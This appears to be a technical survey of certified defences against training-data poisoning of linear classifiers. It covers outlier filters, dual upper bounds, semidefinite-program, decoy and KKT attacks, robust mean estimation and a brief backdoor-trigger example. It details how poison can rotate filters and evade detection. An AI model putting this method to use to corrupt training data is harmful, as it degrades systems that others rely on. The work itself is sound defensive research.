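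Closing the gap between attacks and bounds may require a lot of computation even for simple models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can change only training labels and wants to alter the prediction for one chosen test point. They prove that determining a dataset's robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore compute bounds on the robustness, which they can do quickly for many public datasets.

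## What if the filter is estimated from poisoned data?

At a poisoning budget of 30%, none of the attacks by Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error on MNIST-1-7 above 4% against the oracle filter, which uses the true class means. When the filter instead used means estimated from the poisoned data, their attack raised the error to 40%.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) had already studied attacks on the filter itself. The detector accepts any point within a distance r of the centre of its training data. An attacker who wants it to accept a point further out inserts training points that pull the centre towards that point. A poisoner can move the two class means in the same way, and can also change the direction of the slab filter.

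### How poison turns the slab

Take the earlier example with two features, where the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), r = 3.5 and s = 4. Suppose each class has 100 clean points and ε = 0.3, so the attacker adds 60 points. They place 30 points labelled +1 at (−1, 3) and 30 points labelled −1 at (1, −3). These points move the estimated means to (1.31, 0.69) and (−1.31, −0.69). The following table shows how the filters then score the poisoned points:

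| | With clean means | With poisoned means | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class mean | 4.24 | 3.26 | 3.5 |
| Slab score | 12 | 2.84 | 4 |

Both filters accept all 60 points when they use the poisoned means, but would have rejected them all with the clean means. The line through the means has turned by 28 degrees, and the slab has turned with it. To fit the poisoned points, a learner must give weight to the second feature, which does not distinguish the classes. The learner may then misclassify honest points with unusual values of that feature.

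We can work out how far this goes for attacks with the same symmetry, in which the classes are equally large and the attacker puts half the poison in each, at mirror-image locations. Let D be the distance between the clean means. With clean means, the slab filter lets a point move at most h = s/D towards the other class. With poisoned means, the limit becomes

(1 + ε)(h + 2εr²/D)

provided this is no more than (1 + ε)r, the distance that the sphere filter now allows from the clean mean. In the example, the limit rises from 1 to 1.22 at ε = 0.03 and to 3.69 at ε = 0.3. A move of 3.69 takes a point labelled +1 well into the other class. The limit from the sphere filter rises much less, from 3.5 to 4.55 at ε = 0.3.

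The slab is the weaker of the two filters because its direction depends on the difference between two means. In data with many features, this difference can be small compared with the radius r, so a modest sideways shift of each mean rotates the line between them by a large angle.

### The changed problem

Write F(D_p) for the feasible set that results when the attacker adds D_p. The minimax loss is now

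max over D_p ⊆ F(D_p) of min over θ ∈ Θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

The attack has to pass a filter that it has helped to create. Weak duality still allows the swap, since it makes no assumptions about the set of attacks. Steinhardt and colleagues also let the attacker choose a probability distribution π instead of a list of εn points. An attack π is allowed if every point it uses lies in F(π), the feasible set that π itself produces. Every allowed list of points corresponds to an allowed distribution, so the maximum can only rise. The new dual upper bound is

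Ũ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over allowed π of (the average loss of θ on points drawn from π)

It is still convex in θ, because the collection of allowed attacks does not depend on θ.

The maximum inside Ũ is much harder to compute. With a fixed filter, the worst attack on a given model consisted of copies of a single point. Now whether the filter accepts a point depends on where the others are. Some points may have no loss and serve only to move the means, so that the filter accepts other points that raise the loss. The attacker therefore has to choose all the points together.

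The average of two allowed attacks may also be forbidden. The filters also accept the mirror image of the attack in the example, which places the points labelled +1 at (−1, −3) and those labelled −1 at (1, 3). If the attacker uses half of each attack, the sideways shifts cancel and the estimated means are (1.31, 0) and (−1.31, 0). Every poisoned point is then 3.79 from its class mean and has a slab score of 6.04, so both filters reject the entire attack.

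Proposition 1, which limits the gap between bound and attack, fails for this reason. Its proof combines the worst points from all rounds into one attack, which a fixed filter allows because it allows each point. When the filter is estimated, each round instead produces a complete attack that is allowed on its own, but the average of these attacks may not be. The regret bound still limits the difference between the lowest Ũ found and the training loss that the averaged attack would force. But if the filter removes part of that attack, this loss is not a lower bound on what a real attacker can achieve.

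Running the algorithm for longer may not close the gap either. Sion's theorem requires the attacker to choose from a convex set, but the set of allowed attacks isn't convex, so the minimum of Ũ may be strictly higher than the minimax loss. A valid lower bound requires picking a single allowed attack and training a model on it.

### Points that the filter deletes

The condition D_p ⊆ F(D_p) excludes attacks with points that shift the means before the filter deletes them.

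Suppose the attacker adds one point labelled +1 at (2, 1000) to the 100 clean ones. The estimated mean moves to about (2, 9.9). If the defender sets the radius so that 95% of the class passes, it has to be about 10 or more, because most clean points are now that far from the estimated mean. The sphere filter deletes the distant point, but it now accepts points near (2, 19), far outside the original radius of 3.5.

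Koh and colleagues argue that a single distant point cannot move the mean arbitrarily because the sphere filter would remove it. But in their procedure the defender computes the means before discarding any points, so the argument requires a defender who recomputes the means after each removal. Limits on pixel values also keep a single image from moving the mean very far, but for Dogfish, Koh and colleagues allow the features to take any value. A bound based on Ũ doesn't cover attacks that use a distant point to move the mean.

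### Reducing the attack to four points

For a linear SVM with two classes, Steinhardt and colleagues found a practical way to compute the maximum inside Ũ. They first showed that an attacker needs at most four distinct points, two in each class.

To see why, fix the model θ and take any allowed attack. In each class, divide the poisoned points into those with positive hinge loss and those with zero loss. Replace each group with copies of its average, keeping the total weight the same. Three things need checking:

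- The class means stay the same, because each group keeps its weight and its average. The filter therefore stays the same too.
- The new points pass the filter, because the permitted inputs for each label form a convex set, and an average of points in a convex set lies inside it.
- The total loss stays the same. Where the hinge loss is positive it equals 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩, which is linear in x, so the loss at the average is the average of the losses. The average of points with zero loss also has zero loss.

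This leaves one point with positive loss and one with zero loss in each class. The zero-loss points help the attacker only by moving the means.

### From four points to a small matrix

Now fix the share of the poison that goes to each of the four points. Call these weights π₁ to π₄, where points 1 and 2 are labelled +1, and let p₊ be the share of clean points labelled +1. The estimated positive mean is

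μ̂₊ = (p₊μ₊ + ε(π₁x₁ + π₂x₂)) / (p₊ + ε(π₁ + π₂))

With fixed weights, the estimated positive mean μ̂₊ is a linear combination of three vectors, and so is the negative mean. The sphere filter limits the squared length of x₁ − μ̂₊, which expands into a sum of inner products, such as ⟨x₁, x₂⟩ and ⟨x₁, μ₊⟩, with known coefficients. The slab score is a similar sum, and the loss depends on x₁ only through ⟨θ, x₁⟩.

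The problem therefore depends only on the inner products of seven vectors: the four poisoned points, the two clean means and θ. Let G be the 7 × 7 table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of vectors i and j. G is symmetric, so it has 28 different entries. Six of them involve only θ and the clean means and are known, which leaves 22 unknowns. By comparison, the four points have 3,136 pixel values on MNIST-1-7.

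Not every symmetric table is a table of inner products. If we multiply the seven vectors by any numbers c₁ to c₇ and add them up, the result has a squared length of

Σ c_i c_j G_ij

summed over all i and j, and a squared length is never negative. A symmetric matrix for which this sum is never negative, whatever the numbers c, is called positive semidefinite. Conversely, every positive semidefinite 7 × 7 matrix is the table of inner products of some seven vectors, as long as the space has at least seven dimensions. MNIST-1-7 has 784 and Dogfish has 2,048, so the step from points to matrices loses nothing.

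The remaining problem is a semidefinite program: maximize a linear function of the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, subject to linear constraints on those entries. The matrices that satisfy all these conditions form a convex set. A solver can therefore find the true maximum without getting stuck at a lower one, and it can do so quickly for a 7 × 7 matrix.

A standard factorisation then turns the optimal matrix into seven vectors. We rotate these until three match the actual θ, μ₊ and μ₋, and the other four are the poisoned points. The parts of these points perpendicular to θ and both means can point in any perpendicular directions that preserve the inner products among the four points.

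This program cannot include limits on individual features, because inner products don't determine the value of a particular pixel. As with the fixed filter, the bound still holds, but the attack may use invalid images.

### A bound that depends on a random search

The semidefinite program treats the four weights as fixed. If they were variables too, they would multiply the unknown points in the formula for the means, making the problem nonconvex. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore draw the weights at random many times, solve the program for each draw and keep the highest loss.

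This search may miss the best weights. If it does, the computed value is lower than Ũ(θ) and may be lower than the loss an attacker can force. The value is therefore only an estimate of an upper bound, and the method does not produce a certificate for estimated filters, even in the approximate sense used for fixed filters.

The weakness looks repairable because the four weights add up to 1, which leaves only three free. A grid with steps of 0.05 has 1,771 combinations. A defender could solve the program for every combination and prove a limit on how much the loss can change between neighbouring grid points. Since Ũ(θ) is a valid bound for every θ, they could find a good model by random sampling and then do this for that model alone.

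The attacks don't have this problem. Once the search has found poisoned points that pass the filter, anyone can train a model on them and measure the error, even if more damaging points exist.

### What happened at high and low budgets

At ε = 0.3, the attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With the oracle filter, the certified limits at the same budget were 7% and 10%. Since the classifier and the types of filter were the same, the difference shows how much the earlier certificates depended on the true class means, which no defender has. The attack worked by rotating the slab far enough to let in points well outside the original feasible set.

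A budget of 30% is unrealistically high for most systems, and the defender does better at low budgets. For budgets of up to 5%, the training loss on MNIST-1-7 stayed at or below 0.12. If the random search came close to the true maximum, the usual approximations hold, and every poisoned point passes the filter, a defender with estimated means would misclassify at most about 12% of test images. Koh and colleagues say the 2017 results show that no low-budget attack can significantly raise the error on these two datasets. This claim is justified for the oracle filter but somewhat too strong for an estimated one.

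Experiments by Koh and colleagues also suggest that estimating the means from poisoned data does little harm when the poisoning budget is small. They compared two attackers against a defender who fits the filter to the poisoned mixture. One attacker computed the filter once from the clean data, and the other kept updating it while moving the poisoned points. On Enron, with 3% poison, updating the filter raised the test error by only a few percentage points. Koh and colleagues explain that the updates mainly help the attacker rotate the slab, and the slab filter had lowered the error on Enron by only a few points in the first place. They judged the effect small enough to leave the updates out of their later attacks.

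They also tried a budget of 30% on MNIST-1-7:

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Increase in test error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack, filter computed once | 1.1 |
| Gradient attack, filter updated | 7.5 |
| Semidefinite program | 39 |

Updating the filter clearly mattered here, but even the improved gradient attack did less than a fifth of the damage. Koh and colleagues suggest they may have chosen the step size or the starting points badly, or gradient methods and repeated updates may work poorly at such high budgets.

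The design of the attack may also have contributed. The gradient attack does not account for how moving a point shifts the means. It also uses only one location per class, based on a theorem that assumes a fixed filter, whereas the semidefinite program can use a second location to steer the means. Koh and colleagues also kept their poisoned images within the valid range of pixel values, which the semidefinite program cannot do, so part of the difference may come from this extra restriction on the attacker.

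### Filters with robust means

If the weakness lies in the estimated means, the obvious remedy is to estimate them by a method that poisoned data can't influence much. Steinhardt and colleagues also see a need for outlier filters that are robust to poisoning.

Suppose an estimator guarantees that each estimated mean is within a distance δ of the true one, whatever the attacker does within the budget. Every point that passes the estimated filters then also passes a slightly looser pair of oracle filters, with the thresholds

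r_y + δ for the sphere and s_y + 2δr_y + δD for the slab

where D is now the distance between the true means. The first threshold follows because the centre of the sphere moves by at most δ. For the slab, the vector between the two means changes by at most 2δ in length. An accepted point is within r_y of the estimated mean, so this changes its slab score by at most 2δr_y. Measuring from the true mean instead of the estimated one changes the score by at most another δD.

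Because these looser filters are fixed, the defender can then compute the dual upper bound for them without the semidefinite program or the random search. The bound also covers attacks with points that the filter deletes, because the guarantee on the means holds for any poison within the budget. In the example with two features, δ = 0.1 raises the radius from 3.5 to 3.6 and the slab threshold from 4 to 5.1. The filter may still remove useful clean points, so step (iii) remains an approximation.

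How small δ can be depends on the estimator. With 784 features that each have a standard deviation of 1, a typical point is 28 from its class mean, so the radius r has to be about 28. If all the poisoned points pass the filter and half are in each class, they can move an ordinary mean by up to εr, which is 0.84 at a budget of 3% and 8.4 at 30%.

Taking the median of each feature separately stops a single distant point from moving the centre far, but it does not solve the problem. For bell-shaped data, 3% poison can shift each median by about 0.04, and over 784 features these shifts add up to a distance of about 1.05. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) notes that the error of such medians grows with the number of features. The Tukey median, a different generalisation of the median to many dimensions, avoids this growth but is hard to compute, according to *Outlier-robust Mean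 Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024).

Efficient estimators whose error does not grow with the number of features have existed since 2016. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) gives their error for a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction as a constant times

ε√(log(1/ε))

where ε is the corrupted share of the sample. For spread 1, this is about 0.06 times the constant at 3%. There is evidence that no fast algorithm can do better, since any improvement would take more than polynomial time in a standard model of computation in which algorithms see the data only through statistical averages. In experiments, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) found that the error of such a method was almost the same as the error from random sampling alone.

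These guarantees require assumptions about the clean data. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution would be wrong for word counts, for example. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust learning*, Steinhardt develops estimators that need only a weaker assumption, a bound on certain moments of the data, such as the variance. But the defender has to know such a bound, and cannot reliably measure it on data that may be poisoned.

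High budgets are harder still, because the attacker can put all the poison in one class. With two equal classes and ε = 0.3, poisoned points make up 37.5% of that class. At 50%, no estimator can distinguish the clean half from the poisoned half. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* notes that earlier theoretical methods could tolerate only a very small share of errors, both in theory and in practice.

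A defender with some trusted data can estimate the means from that data instead of from the poisoned data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) computes the same two filters from an initial dataset that the poisoner cannot alter. The means are less accurate if this dataset is small, but the filter is fixed, so the ordinary dual upper bound applies.

Robust or trusted means can only bring the filters close to the oracle version, which was already inadequate for IMDB.

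## Did stronger attacks bear the bounds out?

Later attacks have done little damage where the 2017 upper bounds were low, and stronger attacks have closed part of the gap between the damage done and the bounds where those were high. Most of the evidence comes from Koh and colleagues, who built three new attacks and ran them on the four datasets from the 2017 paper. They capped the attacker's budget at 3%, since a real attacker rarely controls more of the data than that.

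### Five filters

The defender trains an SVM after discarding the 5% of each class that one of five filters scores as most anomalous. All five are data-dependent. Two of them are the sphere and slab filters. The other three work as follows:

- The loss filter first trains a model on the whole mixture and then discards the points with the highest loss under that model.
- The SVD filter (for singular value decomposition) assumes that honest data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and discards the points furthest from it.
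- The nearest-neighbour filter discards points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker doesn't know which filter the defender will use. Koh and colleagues therefore ran each filter separately against the same poisoned points and scored the attack by the lowest test error it caused. This table shows their best results at ε = 3%, next to the 2017 certificates, which assume oracle filters and ε = 30%:

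| Dataset | Clean error | Error under best attack | Attack | 2017 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | hardly changed | gradient | 7% |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 8% | gradient | 10% |
| Enron | 2.9% | 23.7% | improved minimax | too high to protect |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 29.2% | improved minimax | too high to protect |

The order of the datasets matches what the bounds had suggested. On Enron, the gradient attack raised the error to 13% with a budget of only 1%, or about 41 emails.

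However, the image datasets had an easier test than it appears from the table. Koh and colleagues ran their two stronger attacks only on Enron and IMDB, partly because the image datasets already had certificates. MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish faced only the gradient attack, which was the weakest of the three on Enron.

The sphere filter mattered most, because without it the attacker could change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset. At a budget of 1%, for example, removing it would have raised the Dogfish error from 5% to 8%. The loss filter lowered the error on Enron by a few points. The SVD and nearest-neighbour filters made almost no difference, because they look for isolated points and an attacker can put the poison in a few tight clusters, where each poisoned point has plenty of close neighbours.

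### Does 8% on Dogfish contradict the certificate?

The certificate for Dogfish is 10% at a budget of 30%. It also covers smaller budgets, because extra poisoned points cannot lower the smallest training loss a learner can achieve. An error of 8% at a budget of 3% is therefore within the bound.

But a certificate computed for a 3% budget would probably be lower than 10%. Suppose the model behind the certificate for a 30% budget has a clean loss of 0.05, which is about the test loss on Dogfish without poison. The worst permitted point accounts for the other 0.05 of the certificate. With a tenth of the budget, it accounts for only 0.005, so the same model gives a certificate of 0.055, and an error of 8% would exceed it.

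Even then the two results would not contradict each other, because they concern different defences. Steinhardt and colleagues computed the certificate for oracle filters and a cap on the length of θ. Koh and colleagues attacked filters estimated from the mixture and a learner who penalises large weights, and the thresholds may differ too. The certificate also assumes that the loss on clean training data matches the test loss, which is doubtful for Dogfish, and the attackers tuned their step size on the test images. The 8% is thus compatible with the 2017 certificate, but it is a reason not to apply that certificate to a defence that merely resembles the original.

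### Why the original attack fell short

The 2017 algorithm builds its attack to maximise the training loss on clean and poisoned data together. As step (ii) of the derivation showed, this loss can be high simply because the model fits the poisoned data badly, and then the attack does no harm.

The one-feature example with 100 clean points shows how little the training loss reveals. Every clean point has yx = 1, and the filter accepts poisoned points with yx between −5 and 7. Compare two attacks with 21 points:

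| Poisoned points | Training loss forced | Weight learned | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at −5, one at 7 | 1.20 | between 1/7 and 1 | 0% |
| 21 at −5 | 1.20 | −0.2 | 100% |

Both attacks force the same training loss, but the first leaves every prediction correct and the second makes every prediction wrong. The 2017 algorithm finds the first attack if η = 0.2 and ties go to −5 as before. It adds the point at 7 in the second round, when the weight has just become negative and that point has the highest loss. The added point pulls the weight back up, although an attacker wants to push it down.

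Koh and colleagues correct this with "decoy parameters". The attacker first chooses a model they want the defender to learn, then uses only poisoned points with low loss under this decoy. In the example, let the decoy be θ = −0.2. The only permitted point with zero loss under it is yx = −5, so all 21 points go there and the attack succeeds. The restriction also helps against the loss filter, because if the learner ends up near the decoy, it fits the poisoned points well and they no longer stand out.

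A good decoy has a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. If its clean loss is too high, a small amount of poison can't make training produce it instead of some other model. Nobody knows in advance which decoys are attainable, so Koh and colleagues tried 48 for Enron and 18 for IMDB.

On Enron, the decoys raised the error from 10.0% to 23.7%. Both versions of the attack used the same improved method for obtaining whole-number word counts, so the decoys caused the difference. The original version failed against the loss filter, as expected from its objective.

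The decoys also make a second kind of attack possible. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that hold at a minimum, looks directly for poisoned points that make the decoy the best model on the mixture. For an SVM this is a convex problem once the attacker has fixed how much of the poison goes to each class. The attacks compare as follows at ε = 3%, when the attacker computes the filter once from clean data:

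| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Improved minimax | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

For a gradient attack that keeps updating the filter, Koh and colleagues report an Enron error of 21% in one place and 23% in another. With either figure, three quite different methods produce errors within a few points of one another. This might mean they are close to the true worst case, but two of them rely on the same decoys and could miss the same attacks.

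Another advantage of the minimax attack is that it chooses the labels of the poisoned points as it runs, so it also works with more than two classes. On all ten MNIST digits, it raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% with 3% poison.

### A better relaxation for text

Part of the improvement on text comes from handling whole-number word counts differently. Random rounding pushes a document away from its class mean, so Steinhardt and colleagues had to use a stricter distance limit, which weakened their attack.

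Koh and colleagues instead limit the expected squared distance after rounding. For a count of 0.1, the expected square after rounding is 0.1, whereas the square of the fractional count is only 0.01. In the earlier example with 1,000 rare words of weight w, the document with 0.1 of each word has an expected squared distance of 100, which exceeds the limit of 10. Under the new limit, the score can change by at most 10w instead of 100w, and a real document can achieve a change of 10w.

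This change helped the gradient attack by a few percentage points on Enron. It should also help the defender. For a document with whole-number counts, rounding changes nothing, so the two distances are equal and the new set still contains every real document that passes the filter. The new set is also convex and smaller than the old relaxed set, so maximising the loss over it still gives a valid upper bound on M that is never higher than before. Koh and colleagues did not recompute the certificates and leave open whether their improvements could tighten them. It is unknown how much this change would lower the bounds on Enron and IMDB.

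### Why two locations are enough

At a budget of 3%, an attacker adds 124 emails to Enron. By the two-location theorem of Koh and colleagues, the attacker only has to search for two points, one per class, which takes much less computation than searching for 124. The resulting attack is also as concentrated as possible, which helps it get past the nearest-neighbour filter.

The proof for the SVM uses the fact that the gradients of the clean points, the poisoned points and the penalty add up to zero at the learned parameters θ̂, because θ̂ minimizes the training objective. The poisoned points affect this sum only through their total gradient. Each poisoned point with positive hinge loss contributes −yx, so ten such points labelled +1 contribute the same total as ten copies of their average. As in the reduction to four points, the average passes the filter if the permitted inputs for each label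 form a convex set. The average also has positive hinge loss, and therefore gradient −yx, because its value of y⟨θ̂, x⟩ is the average of the original values, which are all below 1.

Points with a product above 1 have zero gradient, so the attacker can leave them out. A point with a product of exactly 1 is at the kink of the hinge loss, where it may contribute only part of −yx. To match a partial contribution, the attacker may need a fractional number of copies of that point.

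For other losses that depend only on y⟨θ, x⟩, the theorem requires a condition on how the slope of the loss changes, and logistic regression meets it. For an SVM with k classes, k(k − 1) locations suffice, which is 90 for the ten digits.

The theorem doesn't cover data-dependent filters, because replacing many points with two may change which points such a filter accepts. Koh and colleagues argue that the change usually favours the attacker, since concentrated points look more normal, but they do not prove it. Whole-number word counts violate the convexity condition, because the average of two documents may contain half a word. The proof also assumes that the penalty's strength does not depend on the number of training points, which matters if the new attack uses fewer points than the old one.

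The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who must add a prescribed whole number of points to each class, the limitation that Costa and colleagues noted. This matters little to someone who only wants a strong attack, because they can round the numbers of copies to whole numbers, train a model on the result and measure the error. But a defender who needs an upper bound can't use the maximum over attacks with two locations as a certificate unless the theorem applies, because the maximum over all attacks could be higher.

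### When more regularisation helps the attacker

Koh and colleagues varied λ, the strength of the defender's penalty on large weights, on Enron while keeping their attacks optimised for λ = 0.09. The test error from attacks against the sphere filter generally rose with λ, even though the penalty limits how much any single point can change the model.

The gradient attack caused an error of at least 18% at λ = 0.09, but less than 10% at λ = 0.009. The improved minimax attack caused an error of at least 23.7% at λ = 0.09 and still reached 22% at λ = 0.009. Regularising less can therefore make some attacks less effective, but it barely reduces the error caused by the strongest one.

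Koh and colleagues attribute the rise to a heavily regularised model having trouble fitting both the clean and the poisoned points. The sphere filter accepts the same poisoned points whatever λ is, so the rise must come from the learner.

The loss filter scores points with a model that depends on λ, so some poisoned points that passed at λ = 0.09 no longer passed when λ changed. The minimax attack still became more damaging at first as λ rose above 0.09, perhaps because its fixed limit on the loss under the decoy left a larger safety margin.

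Koh and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker was wrong about the defender's training method. One defender went through the data only once, and another used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. All three attacks remained effective against the other four filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. An attacker who knows less than the theory assumes may therefore do much less harm. This can't be used to lower a certified bound, because the bound has to hold against an attacker who knows everything.

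### How many points does a given model cost?

A decoy works only if the attacker has enough points to make the learner choose it. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) study how many that takes. They fix a target model θ*, construct an attack that leads the learner towards it, and give a lower bound on the number of points any attack would need.

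The attack resembles the 2017 algorithm, but in each round Suya and colleagues look for the point where the current model's loss most exceeds the target model's loss. Subtracting the target's loss has much the same effect as the decoy restriction, because it rules out points that the target would fit badly.

The convergence proof again uses regret. If the loss is convex and the penalty strongly convex, regret after T points grows like log(T). The largest amount by which the learner's loss exceeds the target's on any point then shrinks like log(T)/T, at least for the best model found along the way. The theorem's formula omits a penalty term that appears in the proof, but this term doesn't grow with T, so the rate is the same.

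For the lower bound, let m be the number of poisoned points and R(θ) the penalty. Suppose the learner picks θ*. Then no other model θ has a lower total on the training data:

L(θ*; D_c) + L(θ*; D_p) + (n + m)R(θ*) ≤ L(θ; D_c) + L(θ; D_p) + (n + m)R(θ)

Each poisoned point can favour θ* over θ by at most the largest loss difference, max [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y)], taken over all points the attacker may use. Rearranging gives

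m ≥ (L(θ*; D_c) − L(θ; D_c) + n(R(θ*) − R(θ))) / (max [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y)] + R(θ) − R(θ*))

The numerator is θ's advantage over θ* on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned point can offset that advantage. The inequality holds for every θ with a positive denominator, so the defender can try many models and keep the highest value.

The one-feature example has no penalty, so R drops out. The target θ* = −0.2 misclassifies all 100 clean points and has a total clean loss of 120, while θ = 1 has a clean loss of zero. The loss difference is largest at yx = −5, where θ = 1 has a loss of 6 and the target has none. The attacker therefore needs at least 120/6 = 20 points. This bound is exact, since 20 points at yx = −5 produce a tie and the 21st makes the learner choose the target.

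Suya and colleagues assume no filter, but suggest that a defence could raise the number of points an attacker needs by restricting which ones are allowed. Reducing the sphere filter's radius from 6 to 3 has this effect in the example. The worst permitted point then has yx = −2, where the loss difference is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, so the bound rises to 120/2.4 = 50 points.

The inequality is closely related to the dual upper bound. Without a penalty, dividing it by n and rearranging gives

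(1/n) L(θ*; D_c) ≤ (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y)]

The right-hand side is U(θ), except that it subtracts the target's own loss on the poisoned point. So it is never higher than U(θ), and it doesn't count loss on the poison as damage the way step (ii) does. With 19 poisoned points, the certificate in the one-feature example was 1.14, which did not exclude a model that gets everything wrong. The new inequality does exclude it, because comparing each negative weight with θ = 1 shows that an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned points to produce any of them.

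Such a check is easy for a model with one weight, but the MNIST-1-7 model has 784. Each bound also applies to only one target model, so certifying a defence this way would mean covering every harmful model, and that problem is no longer convex.

Suya and colleagues computed the bound for SVMs on both image datasets. The bound applies to the model that their attack actually produced, and they stopped the attack once this model was close enough to the target:

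| Dataset | Target error | Points used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 5% | 1,737 | 874 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 10% | 32 | 15 |
| Dogfish | 20% | 89 | 45 |
| Dogfish | 30% | 169 | 83 |

On MNIST-1-7, even with no filter in place, the attack needed 13% extra data to raise the error to about 5%, so it is unsurprising that the filtered attacks achieved so little there with a 3% budget. On Dogfish, the unfiltered attack raised the error to about 10% with 32 images, or 1.8% extra data. With the filters in place, Koh and colleagues reached only 8% with 54 images.

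The attack used between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many points as the lower bound, so more efficient attacks on the same models may exist. The gap was smaller on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, where the goal was to make the model classify one group of low-income people as high earners. For one such group, the attack used 1,866 points and the lower bound was 1,667.

An attack with fewer than the 874 points for MNIST-1-7 might still raise the error to 5%. Suya and colleagues chose their target models with the heuristic that Koh and colleagues had used for decoys, and another model with the same error might require fewer points.

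## What fails without convexity and norm bounds, and which certificates do without them?

The bounds so far concern linear classifiers with a convex loss, and most of them also limit how far out a poisoned point can lie. A reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues called these strong assumptions and asked whether the framework would still be relevant without them. Part of it would be, because each assumption supports a different step of the argument:

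| Assumption | What depends on it | What holds without it |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is convex in θ | Training reaches the true minimum; U is convex; regret is small; the swap loses little | M ≤ U(θ) for every θ |
| F is convex for each label | The worst point is easy to find; a few locations can replace many poisoned points | U is still convex |
| Inputs have limited length | The worst loss is finite; the regret and train–test bounds are finite | M ≤ U(θ), but U(θ) may be infinite |
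| θ has limited length | Regret is small; training and test loss are close | M ≤ U(θ) for every θ |

The convexity of F is the easiest assumption to drop. For an SVM or logistic regression, finding the worst point only requires minimising a linear function over F, and Steinhardt and colleagues note that dynamic programming can often do this even when F is discrete.

### One distant point

Take the one-feature example with 100 clean points at yx = 1, but remove the filter. The attacker adds a single point at yx = −101. For weights between −1/101 and 1, the total hinge loss is

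100(1 − θ) + (1 + 101θ) = 101 + θ

The learner therefore moves to the lower end, θ = −1/101, and misclassifies every clean point. Capping the length of θ at 2, as before, doesn't help because this θ is already far below the cap.

Without a filter, every nonzero weight has an infinite worst-case loss, so the minimum of the dual upper bound U is U(0) = 1 + ε = 1.01. The attack causes a clean loss of 1.0099, so the certificate is nearly exact, but it is useless because the learner has no protection.

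### A bad minimum

The defender could instead limit the loss itself, as Koh and colleagues suggest. Suppose no point can have a loss above 2:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = min(2, max(0, 1 − yθx))

This loss is still at least 1 on every misclassified point, and it stays finite however far out the attacker places a point. But it is no longer convex in θ.

With the filter restored, yx lies between −5 and 7, and the attacker places 21 points at yx = −5. At θ = 1, the clean loss is zero and the worst permitted loss is 2, so U(1) = 0.21 × 2 = 0.42. With the ordinary hinge loss, the certificate for the same budget was 1.21, so capping the loss seems to have improved the defence.

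If we train the model by gradient descent with small steps from θ = 0, the clean points push the weight up with a total force of 100, and the poisoned points push it down with a force of 21 × 5 = 105. The weight falls to −0.2, where the poisoned points reach zero loss, and stays there. The model misclassifies every clean point and has an average clean loss of 1.2, almost three times the certificate.

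The inequality M ≤ 0.42 is still true, since a learner that found the best weight would have a total loss of at most 0.42. The actual learner stopped in a local minimum, so M does not bound its loss. In this example, a second run starting at θ = 1 would have found the better solution, but a neural network has too many possible starting points to check them all. Steinhardt and colleagues concede that their upper bounds are invalid for non-convex losses for this reason, although the algorithm may still produce useful attacks.

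The worst point is also harder to find with a neural network, because the network's output is not linear in its input. As a result, even the bound on M becomes unreliable.

### Training only the last layer

For Dogfish, Steinhardt and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving the neural network that supplies the features unchanged. They trained only the SVM, which is a convex problem. The certificate covers all feature vectors that pass the filter, including those that no photograph could produce, so an attacker who must submit real photographs can do no more damage than the certified bound.

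This works only if the attacker had no influence on the network. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) trained a deep network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, with a trigger and a false label on 1% of the images. The triggered images were indistinguishable from clean images of their true class in their pixels, but in the network's learned features they moved towards the class named by the false label. A sphere filter on those features would probably accept them, since it only checks a point's distance from the mean of its labelled class.

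### What a norm ball misses

Even with clean features, a sphere filter lets an attacker use the whole radius in a single direction. In the earlier example with 10,000 irrelevant words, the attacker could place a poisoned point 10 units from the mean, or 100 standard deviations in that direction. A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked whether a defender who knows the true means could also use the covariance, which describes how much the data vary in each direction.

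The covariance exposes this attack. If 3% poison lies 10 units out in the same direction, the variance along that direction rises from 0.01 to about 2.8, while the other directions look normal. To add no more variance than the honest points have, the attacker has to keep the poison within about 0.6 units, or six standard deviations.

The attacker could also spread the poison over many directions, but then the points no longer all shift the mean the same way. If a share p of the data adds variance v along some direction, it can shift the mean along that direction by at most √(pv). With p = 0.03 and v = 0.01, the limit is 0.017, compared with about 0.3 under the sphere filter alone.

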